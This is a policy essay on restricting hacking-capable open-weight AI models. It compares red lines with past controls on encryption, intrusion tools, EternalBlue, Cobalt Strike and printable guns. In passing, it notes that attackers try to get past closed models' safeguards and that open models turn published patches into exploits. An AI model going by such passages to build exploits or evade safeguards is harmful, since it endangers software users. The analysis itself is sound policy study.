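Police would have to show what a suspicious file was for. That may be easy if the training images or a sales description are on the same computer. Otherwise, somebody may have to test the model, which could produce illegal images. The Act protects people who handle a model for criminal investigations, and lets ministers authorise other organisations to possess such models for purposes like safety testing.

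Nobody can have been prosecuted yet under the new offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, because the official text still marks the section as "prospective". The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but most of it starts only when ministers set a date by regulation. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only certain provisions took effect on June 29. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance in October on a neighbouring set of offences, which covers tools that make fake intimate images. Its title refers to making and supplying these tools rather than possessing them.

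The same approach would face constitutional problems in the United States. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge against Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images, because the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images remained, and the government appealed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines how far British law differs and what that means for investigators.

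A possession offence could be extended to qualifying models, but the British wording would cover only some of them. It would cover a version of GLM-5.3 fine-tuned for hacking hospitals, but not the original, which millions of people might want for ordinary programming. A ban on the original would have to name the model or set a measurable level of ability, and owners would need some way to know that their copy was illegal.

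Enforcement would still begin with some other clue. The Act lets border officers make travellers unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse images. Software then compares the files with a police database, which takes about 15 seconds. In a trial with 44 devices whose owners had consented, 70 percent yielded useful intelligence, though at most a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. Officers could in principle check for known model files this way. But an exact match would fail if someone had quantized the model or fine-tuned it slightly, because either changes the file. The check would also miss most desktop computers, since their owners never take them through an airport.

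### The wave of October 2026

GLM-5.3 was the first real test of making a model about as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview available for download. Z.ai published the weights around the end of August 2026. By early October, little public evidence of a disaster had appeared, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings had been exaggerated. He even claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April.

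In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert acknowledged that the danger to computer networks was more tangible than earlier fears about open models, especially those about biology. In October he still expected more security incidents after a leak, but he thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than cause a sudden jump in risk. He also said that the predictions of crippling attacks from the current open models were falsifiable.

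People in the security field called the events of later that month "Black October". Researchers disclosed critical flaws, including one known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a widely used code management system. Reports of hacks also increased, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), a podcast from October 25, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong.

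Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He admitted that he should have defined "fine" more precisely. He meant an expensive and turbulent period in which technology companies have to work much harder to keep people safe, but public infrastructure does not go down. He conceded that the word undersold what was coming to someone who had not expected any turbulence. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had described a new era of instability in measured terms.

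Lambert sees the strain on incident-response teams as a sign that the system is working, because people are fixing the flaws. He treats the Binance incident as poor evidence, since cryptocurrency firms have always suffered large thefts. Both points are reasonable, but together they make his prediction hard to refute, because almost any outcome short of a failed power grid could count as fine.

His claim about April also wouldn't follow even if September had been completely quiet. Defenders spent part of the time before GLM-5.3 arrived repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so the same model would have been more dangerous in April.

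Figures from the security firm VulnCheck seem to support the calmer view. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers used stayed at 1.4 percent while the total grew from fewer than 50,000 to 100,000, which implies that the number used roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The percentage could still rise, because attackers may not yet have used flaws published in October, and victims don't notice every attack. VulnCheck's figure also gives a flaw used against one company the same weight as a flaw used against 10,000.

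### Separating out the effect of open weights

The October wave is of limited use as evidence about red lines because nobody can show how much of it came from people using GLM-5.3. VulnCheck's figures cover the effects of all AI, and closed models were improving at the same time. Many researchers and companies used closed models to search for flaws, and attackers could try to get past those models' safeguards.

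Disclosure delays make the connection to GLM-5.3 less clear. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish, and 90 days is a common limit. A flaw that became public in late October may have been found in late July, before anyone outside Z.ai and its partners had the model. On the same schedule, some of the flaws people found with GLM-5.3 in September would not become public until December.

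The model could still have made the wave more dangerous without finding any of the flaws. It can turn published fixes into working attacks, as in Epoch AI's Firefox study, so every batch of fixes provides more material for attacks, even when a closed model discovered the flaws. Lambert points out that an attacker using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, which adds a step but not a difficult one.

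People also get better at using a model after its release. According to a Lawfare article, vulnerability researchers were becoming more skilled at finding bugs with open-weight models. Comparing the weeks before and after a release would miss that slower improvement, and comparing longer periods would include the effects of newer models.

Another Lawfare article suggests that governments collect the missing data before deciding what to do. The data would cover how many previously unknown flaws each new release uncovers, how severe they are, whether software makers are fixing them, and how much people can find with older and open models. Those figures would be more informative than a total for all AI. To measure harm, investigators would also need to record which model an attacker used and where it ran, but they can rarely establish either without seizing the attacker's computer or getting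 a host's logs.

Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide for 19 days in June, which might offer a small natural experiment. If people were finding most of the new flaws with closed models, reports should have dipped some weeks later. But other closed models stayed online, and such a short dip would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Predictions about a first terrorist attack

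Most of the evidence so far concerns espionage, fraud and abuse images, while many red lines are meant to prevent rare disasters. Counting past incidents reveals little about the risk of such disasters. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 15, 2026), by Stephen Casper and several co-authors, instead uses a pre-mortem, in which people assume that a failure has already happened and work out how it could have come about.

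The paper examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Distributors matter for open models because a download site or hosting company may be the last organisation able to intervene. The paper describes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

The Belfer Center predictions were written down in advance, which guards against hindsight bias. After a real attack, supporters of open models will be tempted to say that the attacker could have managed without AI, and opponents will be tempted to blame the release. Both sides can check those claims against the predictions. The predictions don't show how likely such an attack is, though, and a single event could match several of them by chance.

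Checking them would also depend on what evidence the attacker left behind. If the model ran on a company's servers, investigators could ask the company for its logs. If it ran at home, they might seize the computer and find the weights and saved conversations, or find that the disk had been erased.

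## Historical cases of controlling dual-use software

No government has yet tried to enforce a capability red line on an AI model that runs on consumer hardware. But governments and companies have spent more than 30 years trying to control dual-use software, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Encryption programs, hacking tools and design files for printable guns are all easy to copy and can be used on equipment that individuals own.

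### Encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the government tried to keep strong products away from the foreign targets of its intelligence agencies.

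That June, the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which brought strong email encryption to home computers. Other people uploaded it to American networks, and copies reached other countries within days. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into Zimmermann in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges.

US export rules on encryption treated printed code and code on disk differently. In 1994, the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not a floppy disk containing the book's source code. The following year, MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. In 1997, the company of PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, printed the code of a new version on about 6,000 pages, which volunteers in Europe legally bought, scanned and turned back into a working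 program.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rule in court, arguing that source code is speech. In June 1992, he had sent the State Department the source code of an encryption program, Snuffle, with papers explaining it (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). The government replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to publish it in any form (Quimbee, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). In May 1999, two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed with him. The majority opinion found that the export rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme" (Fletcher, 1999).

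The victory never became a lasting precedent because the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) had warned within days of the decision that it was a "huge 'if'" whether it would remain the law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back in April 2000. The new rules of January 2000 let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review, and let anyone post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

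By then, strong encryption had been available abroad for almost nine years, but the controls had still weakened most of the products that ordinary people used. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export software with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try:

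number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Three years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that backed Bernstein, built a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, it would take 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key and about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key.

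Lotus went further to get an export licence for its office software, Notes. Notes used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key to the message in a form that only the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read, so the NSA had to guess only the other 40 bits.

In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that US export controls on encryption were costing American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. The controls also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that an attacker could trick some modern browsers and servers into using the weak export-grade encryption of the 1990s, which many servers still supported. Breaking an export-grade key cost about $100 in rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring weak keys.

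The controls shaped what companies sold but had little effect on anyone willing to look for PGP. A similar rule for AI models might keep a qualifying model out of popular apps, and so away from people who use whatever is at hand, but someone planning an attack would be more likely to go looking for the model, as PGP users did for PGP.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods they will control. Each country writes its own export rules. In December 2013, after reports that governments had used commercial spyware against dissidents, the members added "intrusion software" to the list. They defined it roughly as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

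Members mostly wanted to control companies like FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments. Victims and researchers also have copies of the malware, so members tried to avoid banning it and instead controlled the systems and knowledge for creating, delivering and operating it. But security researchers need much of the same knowledge to find and report flaws.

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule on exports of hacking tools. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department would usually have refused licences for tools that used previously unknown flaws. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign software maker proof of a flaw in its own product, and that a multinational company might need one to discuss an attack with its own foreign staff. That year, HP withdrew its sponsorship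 of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, which existed to get flaws fixed, because of the legal complications.

Commerce dropped the draft, and the US government reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017, they agreed to exempt the technical information that people exchange when they disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software that operates malware so that it covers only software for "command and control".

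The US rule appeared in October 2021, almost eight years after the original listing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), covered items still need a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), creates a new exception that allows exports to most destinations but generally excludes sales to the governments of countries such as China and Russia.

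Exporters still need legal advice on the exception. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls it "highly fact-specific" and predicts it will help with only a narrow range of exports. Goodwin's *Commerce to Impose Long-Anticipated Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) lists antivirus developers, research organisations and system administrators, as well as makers of attack tools, among those the rule may affect.

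The export controls gave governments some power over companies that sell spyware. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the controls don't help once the tools leak. Hackers published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files in July 2015, and criminals were using an exploit from the leak within days.

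The American rule also exempts published software, just as the export rules for AI models exempt open weights. A programmer can therefore post a hacking tool publicly online without a licence, even though a company selling a similar tool privately may need one.

### EternalBlue

A government can also try to control a dangerous tool by keeping it secret. The NSA found a flaw in Windows' network file sharing and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. US agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

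A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and began publishing parts of it in August 2016. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised what the group might have.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft patches supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| May 12 | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
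| June 27 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Nearly all the infected computers that the security company Kaspersky could see ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. In England, the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments and cost the health service about £92 million.

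The researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. This was luck, because the attackers could easily have left out the check. NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, could not be stopped this way. It also spread using stolen passwords, so even patched computers could catch it from others on the same network.

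Secrecy worked for years and then failed completely, but it was imperfect even before the leak. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, and thought the group had probably reconstructed them from an attack it observed. Developers of closed models face both dangers, since someone can steal the weights or distil the model from its answers.

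### The campaign against unlicensed Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that companies use to test their defences by simulating attacks. Its maker, Fortra, checks customers before selling them a licence, but criminals copy older versions and remove the licence check. Attackers used one of these "cracked" copies in the 2021 attack that crippled Ireland's health service. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes how Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, set out to remove such copies.

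Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC targeted the servers that attackers use to run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. An attacker who uses Cobalt Strike puts a small program on the victim's computer, which contacts the attacker's server for instructions. Investigators can scan the internet for servers that behave this way, and a number embedded in the software helps them tell licensed copies from cracked ones. In March 2023, a US court let the three organisations seize web addresses and disrupt servers. They also sent notices to hosting companies around the world.

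TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* reports that, before the campaign began, Microsoft had linked cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft says elsewhere that hackers had used cracked copies in attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in the wild had fallen by 80 percent in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that the time attackers' servers stayed online had dropped to less than a week in the United States, and credits automated notices sent to hosting companies. Police also helped through an operation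 coordinated by Europol, which reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies during one week in June 2024. The companies took down 593 of them.

This is the best measured success of the four cases, but the measurement comes from the company that sells the software and covers only servers that investigators could find. Some attackers probably switched to other tools, so attacks probably fell by less than 80 percent. One alternative was Sliver, a free open-source tool with similar functions that Microsoft had seen criminals adopting by 2022. A server that lasts six days can still be useful to ransomware gangs, which often finish their work inside a network in about that time.

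The method depends on a connection that outsiders can see, and a language model running on the attacker's own computer doesn't need one. Investigators could still look for the server that controls an attack, whether a model or a person is sending the commands.

### Printable gun files

In May 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol made mostly on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the company to remove them because posting them online could count as exporting weapons data. The company complied, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

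Defense Distributed sued the federal government in 2015 and reached a settlement in 2018 that would have allowed it to publish its files for 3D-printed guns, but several states got a court to block the settlement. In 2020, the federal government moved the files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce rules usually exempt published information, but the government wrote an exception, so someone who wants to post code online that is ready to make a gun on a 3D printer may still need a licence. The exception survived the states' legal challenge, so American export law already has a model for controlling a published file, though it applies only to people whom American courts can reach.

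A 2018 New Jersey law made it a crime to give code for printing guns to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed challenged the law, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against the company in an opinion by Krause (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court found that code can be protected speech but that the company hadn't presented enough facts to show its own code was expressive.

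Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to review the case, arguing that the ruling created a disagreement between appeals courts over when the Constitution protects code (Defense Distributed, 2026). The justices had not agreed to hear the case when Josh C wrote *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

The litigation has lasted more than a decade, and the files are still easy to find. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) reports that American police recovered nearly 27,500 privately made guns in crimes and submitted them for federal tracing in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The figures don't separate printed guns from those built from kits, and police have become better at reporting both.

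### Blocking the print

New York and California have now turned from restricting files for 3D-printed guns to regulating the printers. A rule requiring a consumer machine to block certain jobs is the closest existing parallel to requiring a laptop to block a qualifying model.

New York's May 2026 law, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines "blocking technology" as something that stops a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked that the file won't produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition also covers computer-controlled machines that cut parts out of solid material. The state may build a library of gun designs for developers to test their algorithms on, but it would have to protect it from theft.

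The requirement is due to apply from about the middle of 2029, roughly three years after the law takes effect. The state has 90 days from the effective date to convene a working group, the group has a year to make recommendations, and officials then have nine months to write the rules. The sales ban in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) starts a year after the rules. If the working group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

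Once the ban applies, a gun-industry company that breaks it will face a $5,000 penalty per printer. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unrestricted machine.

California's version, AB 2047, is weaker. *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) announced its signing on September 26. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether the standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the state gets up to two years to issue guidance or regulations, and shops may then sell only printers that comply. If no standard exists by July 1, 2029, the state can stop checking.

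Earlier drafts of California's bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing set fixed dates and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology to make guns, but the legislature removed both provisions. The law exempts existing printers (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*). Lieb's article puts the number of 3D printers worldwide at more than 3 million, up from about 30,000 in 2012, and some cost a few hundred dollars.

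Experts disagree about whether blocking can work. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-recognition software, told Lieb that the technology is ready. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws but told Lieb "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print elsewhere. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts, and that designers could make a gun look like a hand drill. Stevenson therefore expects ASTM never to publish a standard, which would leave the California law without effect.

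EFF compares blocking printed guns with blocking copies of banknotes. Some photocopiers and image programs can recognize money and refuse to copy it because every genuine note of a given type has the same design. Guns can take any number of shapes, so a detector broad enough to catch them all will also reject many lawful objects. If 3 million printers each ran one lawful job a week, a detector that wrongly blocked 1 percent of those jobs would stop 30,000 a week.

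EFF also objects to the part of New York's law that restricts sharing gun files. Legislators reduced the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour and added an exception for people who reasonably believe the recipient won't print the gun illegally. It isn't clear whether the exception also protects someone who possesses a file intending to share it.

Both states are large markets, and *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will change every printer they make if the rules take effect. Neither law has produced any results yet. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) repeats state figures that California police recovered 37 percent fewer untraceable guns in crimes in 2025 than in 2021, but that fall came before the printer law, so other rules, such as those on gun kits, are a more likely cause.

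In 2021, the chip company NVIDIA wanted cryptocurrency miners to stop buying up its gaming cards, so it designed new ones to run at about half speed when they detected Ethereum mining. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

Ethereum mining was one well-known calculation, so it was much easier to recognise than a dangerous language model. A graphics card runs nearly the same arithmetic for a harmless model as for one that crosses a red line. Checking the weights against a list of banned files would miss altered copies, just as a 3D printer's list of known gun designs would miss an altered design. A graphics driver also can't run weeks of capability tests before each use.

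### Comparing the cases with a laptop model

The last row describes a model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

| Case | File size | Hardware needed | Skill needed | Publishers | Defence available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Under 1 MB | Home computer | Low | One programmer, then many sites | Police could seize computers or obtain keys | Spread worldwide, while most exported products stayed weak until 2000 |
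| Intrusion software | Usually megabytes | Computer and server | High to build, lower to use | Dozens of companies | Patches and malware detection | Control over some sellers, eight years of negotiation |
| EternalBlue | Under 1 MB | Any computer | Moderate | One group of leakers | Patch released 31 days before the leak | Mass attacks on unpatched computers |
| Cobalt Strike | Tens of MB | Computer and server | Moderate | One seller, many pirates | Server takedowns and malware detection | 80% fewer unlicensed copies seen |
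| Printable guns | A few MB | Printer from several hundred dollars | Moderate | One company, then many designers | Arrest and seizure | Files still available, printer rules not yet in force |
| Laptop model past a red line | 15 GB | Gaming card or good laptop | Low to run, high to train | Few at first, perhaps many later | Patches for hacking, far less for biology | Untested |

The larger size of model weights makes little difference to download time. Downloading 15 gigabytes takes 20 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, while a 300-kilobyte program in 1991 took about 17 minutes over a common 2,400-bit-per-second modem. Printing the file in a book is no longer a practical way around the rules, though, because the weights would fill about 10 million pages.

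A single Microsoft patch protected every computer that installed it from the EternalBlue exploit. A model that crosses a hacking red line can keep producing new exploits, as GLM-5.3 did against six successive versions of Firefox, so defenders have to keep patching for as long as it can find flaws. They can use models to look for the same flaws, but someone still has to install the updates. WannaCry, which used EternalBlue, caused its damage two months after Microsoft released the patch.

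Protecting people from a biological attack can take much longer than updating software. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines at record speed, but the first Western authorisation came almost 11 months after the virus's genome became public, and people then had to be able and willing to get the injection. A delay that leaves ample time to fix a browser could be far too short for a new disease. The relatively mild outcome of publishing encryption, or even hacking tools, is therefore weak evidence about what would follow from publishing a model that crosses a biological red line.

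The cost of training makes the comparison more favourable to regulators. One programmer could write PGP, and a small group could design a plastic pistol, so there was no practical way to control who made them. Training a model like the one in the table takes a much larger budget and a skilled team. Governments can find such developers more easily than they can find hobbyists, at least while few developers can train a dangerous small model. EternalBlue is the closest match because it took rare expertise to make but was easy to copy. It stayed mostly contained until it leaked from the one agency that held it, after which nobody could stop it from spreading.

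The controls that worked best relied on companies that had business to lose. Netscape weakened its browser because it wanted to sell abroad, spyware makers needed export licences, and hosting companies answered takedown notices. Most developers capable of training a qualifying model are companies too. But the people who would strip its safeguards or repost its weights may have no business to protect, so the same pressure won't necessarily affect them. Just Security points out that states may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend more on open ones. Keeping a qualifying model unpublished would therefore have the most effect on groups that can't train their own.

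These cases may also make control look harder than it is. PGP and EternalBlue are famous because they escaped control, whereas an exploit that an agency kept secret until it was useless has no public history, and nobody knows how many such exploits there are.

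## Policy arguments for slowing the spread or preparing for it

Past controls on encryption and hacking tools delayed their spread but didn't stop it. If a qualifying model that fits on a laptop is coming, governments can try to lengthen the delay, use it to prepare, or both.

### Whether defenders keep the better model

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of what happens as training gets cheaper:

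performance = f_a(f_h(dollars spent))

Here f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

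Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The developers with the largest budgets used the same improvements to build much better models.

If the pattern holds for dangerous abilities, the richest developers will reach each one first. By the time a small group can reproduce it, those developers will have a stronger model, which defenders could use to find software flaws before attackers find them with the weaker one.

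The access effect alone is fairly slow. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that language-model algorithms double in efficiency every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. The performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two years. Together, they halve the cost of a given ability roughly every six months. An ability that costs $100 million to train would take about 28 months to fall to $4.5 million, the price of the dense 30-billion-parameter example, or 19 to 38 months across the range of efficiency estimates.

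Epoch AI measured a lag of only 6 to 12 months between the best closed models and models that run on a gaming graphics card. One likely reason the lag is shorter than the basic model predicts is that the basic model assumes everyone trains from scratch, whereas in practice people download weights or distil a stronger model. Slowing distillation and the release of weights could therefore gain more time than slowing the fall in training costs.

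The defenders' lead can also shrink on tasks that have a performance ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a better model adds almost nothing. Near a ceiling, others keep catching up because the leaders have little room to improve. The leaders could still run many more copies of their models, which helps with searching code.

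In other fields, attack may be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Defenders' lead is also smaller against a hostile state than against a lone hobbyist. A hospital can't benefit from a superior defensive model if nobody has paid to connect it to the hospital's network, or if privacy law forbids the connection.

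Specialised models could eliminate the early warning. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 around the same time. A dangerous ability in a model that needs so little computation to train might appear first in a university laboratory.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, society knows what malicious people will soon be able to do and can build defences.

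Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The first kind can keep targeting whichever computing clusters are largest. Enforcing a red line on a fixed capability means covering more and more people, because the capability gets cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

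Toner still supports limited delays. Developers can keep new abilities private for a while, and better tests can reveal sooner which abilities are coming. But Toner rejects a permanent attempt to keep everyone away from models that already exist or soon will.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, for example through criminal penalties. Defence stops the use from causing harm, for example by patching a server before it is attacked. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as backups do after a ransomware attack. The paper presents these measures as a complement to controls on AI, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows and block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

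There is little evidence yet that resilience efforts work fast enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Toner admits that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the preparation period without warning.

### What a few months could buy

Suppose a closed model turns out to have a dangerous hacking ability. Defenders spend one month using it to look for flaws in important software and three months writing fixes, in line with the common 90-day disclosure limit. After that, careful users install half of the outstanding updates every month, while slow organisations, such as hospitals with old equipment, take six months to install half.

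| Buffer (months) | Left for installing (months) | Careful users still exposed | Slow organisations still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 25% | 79% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 18 | 14 | Under 0.01% | 20% |
| 24 | 20 | Under 0.01% | 10% |

If these assumed installation rates are right, having a year instead of six months would protect nearly all the careful users. Hospitals would need years at their usual pace, so a government would do better to help them update faster by paying for technicians and spare machines.

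Writing the fixes is cheap by comparison. Z.ai says its models have found more than 1,000 serious flaws. If each took an engineer two weeks to fix, the total would be about 40 years of work, or $8 million at $200,000 a year. Finishing in three months would take 160 engineers who know the code, and finding them may be harder than finding the money.

The laptop model's ability is fixed, which helps defenders because they can search for flaws with an equally good model before the laptop model arrives. Suppose each side's model finds 80 percent of the flaws in a program, independently of the other. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers will find 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent, of the original flaws. If defenders have a stronger model that finds 95 percent, attackers will find 4 percent. Both models would probably find the same easy flaws, which would leave attackers fewer, but programmers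 keep adding new ones.

Defenders have a shorter buffer against attackers who can run large open-weight models. On current measurements, a criminal group that can rent or buy data-centre hardware has to wait only four to seven months for a given hacking ability. In the example, that would leave defenders at most three months to install their fixes. The longer buffer applies only to attackers who have to wait for a laptop version.

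DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA check their orders and customers, is one of the most practical preparations against biological weapons. If 100 suppliers each needed an extra $500,000 a year for software and staff, better screening would cost $50 million a year. A government could also use a six-month buffer to place harmless test orders and find out which companies miss them.

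Making screening compulsory takes longer. President Biden's AI order called for screening rules in October 2023. The White House published them in April 2024 and gave federally funded buyers until April 2025 to comply. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. Eighteen months was not enough to establish a lasting rule in one country, even for federally funded buyers.

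Partial screening also protects less than the percentage covered suggests. If companies raise the share of orders they screen from 80 to 95 percent, an attacker can still look for a supplier that handles the remaining 5 percent. Laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA in-house, so the rules would have to cover those too. A government that waits for a closed model to cross the biological red line before it starts work on screening will probably be too late.

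### How much delay is worth paying for

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for putting most effort into preparation. They estimate that restricting access gains a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind restricted ones. To gain more time, governments would have to license models and decide what research people may publish. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could then defeat the system, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences.

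They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool. The comparison is limited because a skilled person usually has to turn the crash a fuzzer reports into an attack, while GLM-5.3 did that work itself against Firefox.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict one company with an order. This difficulty is also the best argument against relying on preparation. If a government would waste a 12-month buffer, a policy that depends on using it well is no more realistic than one that depends on controlling downloads.

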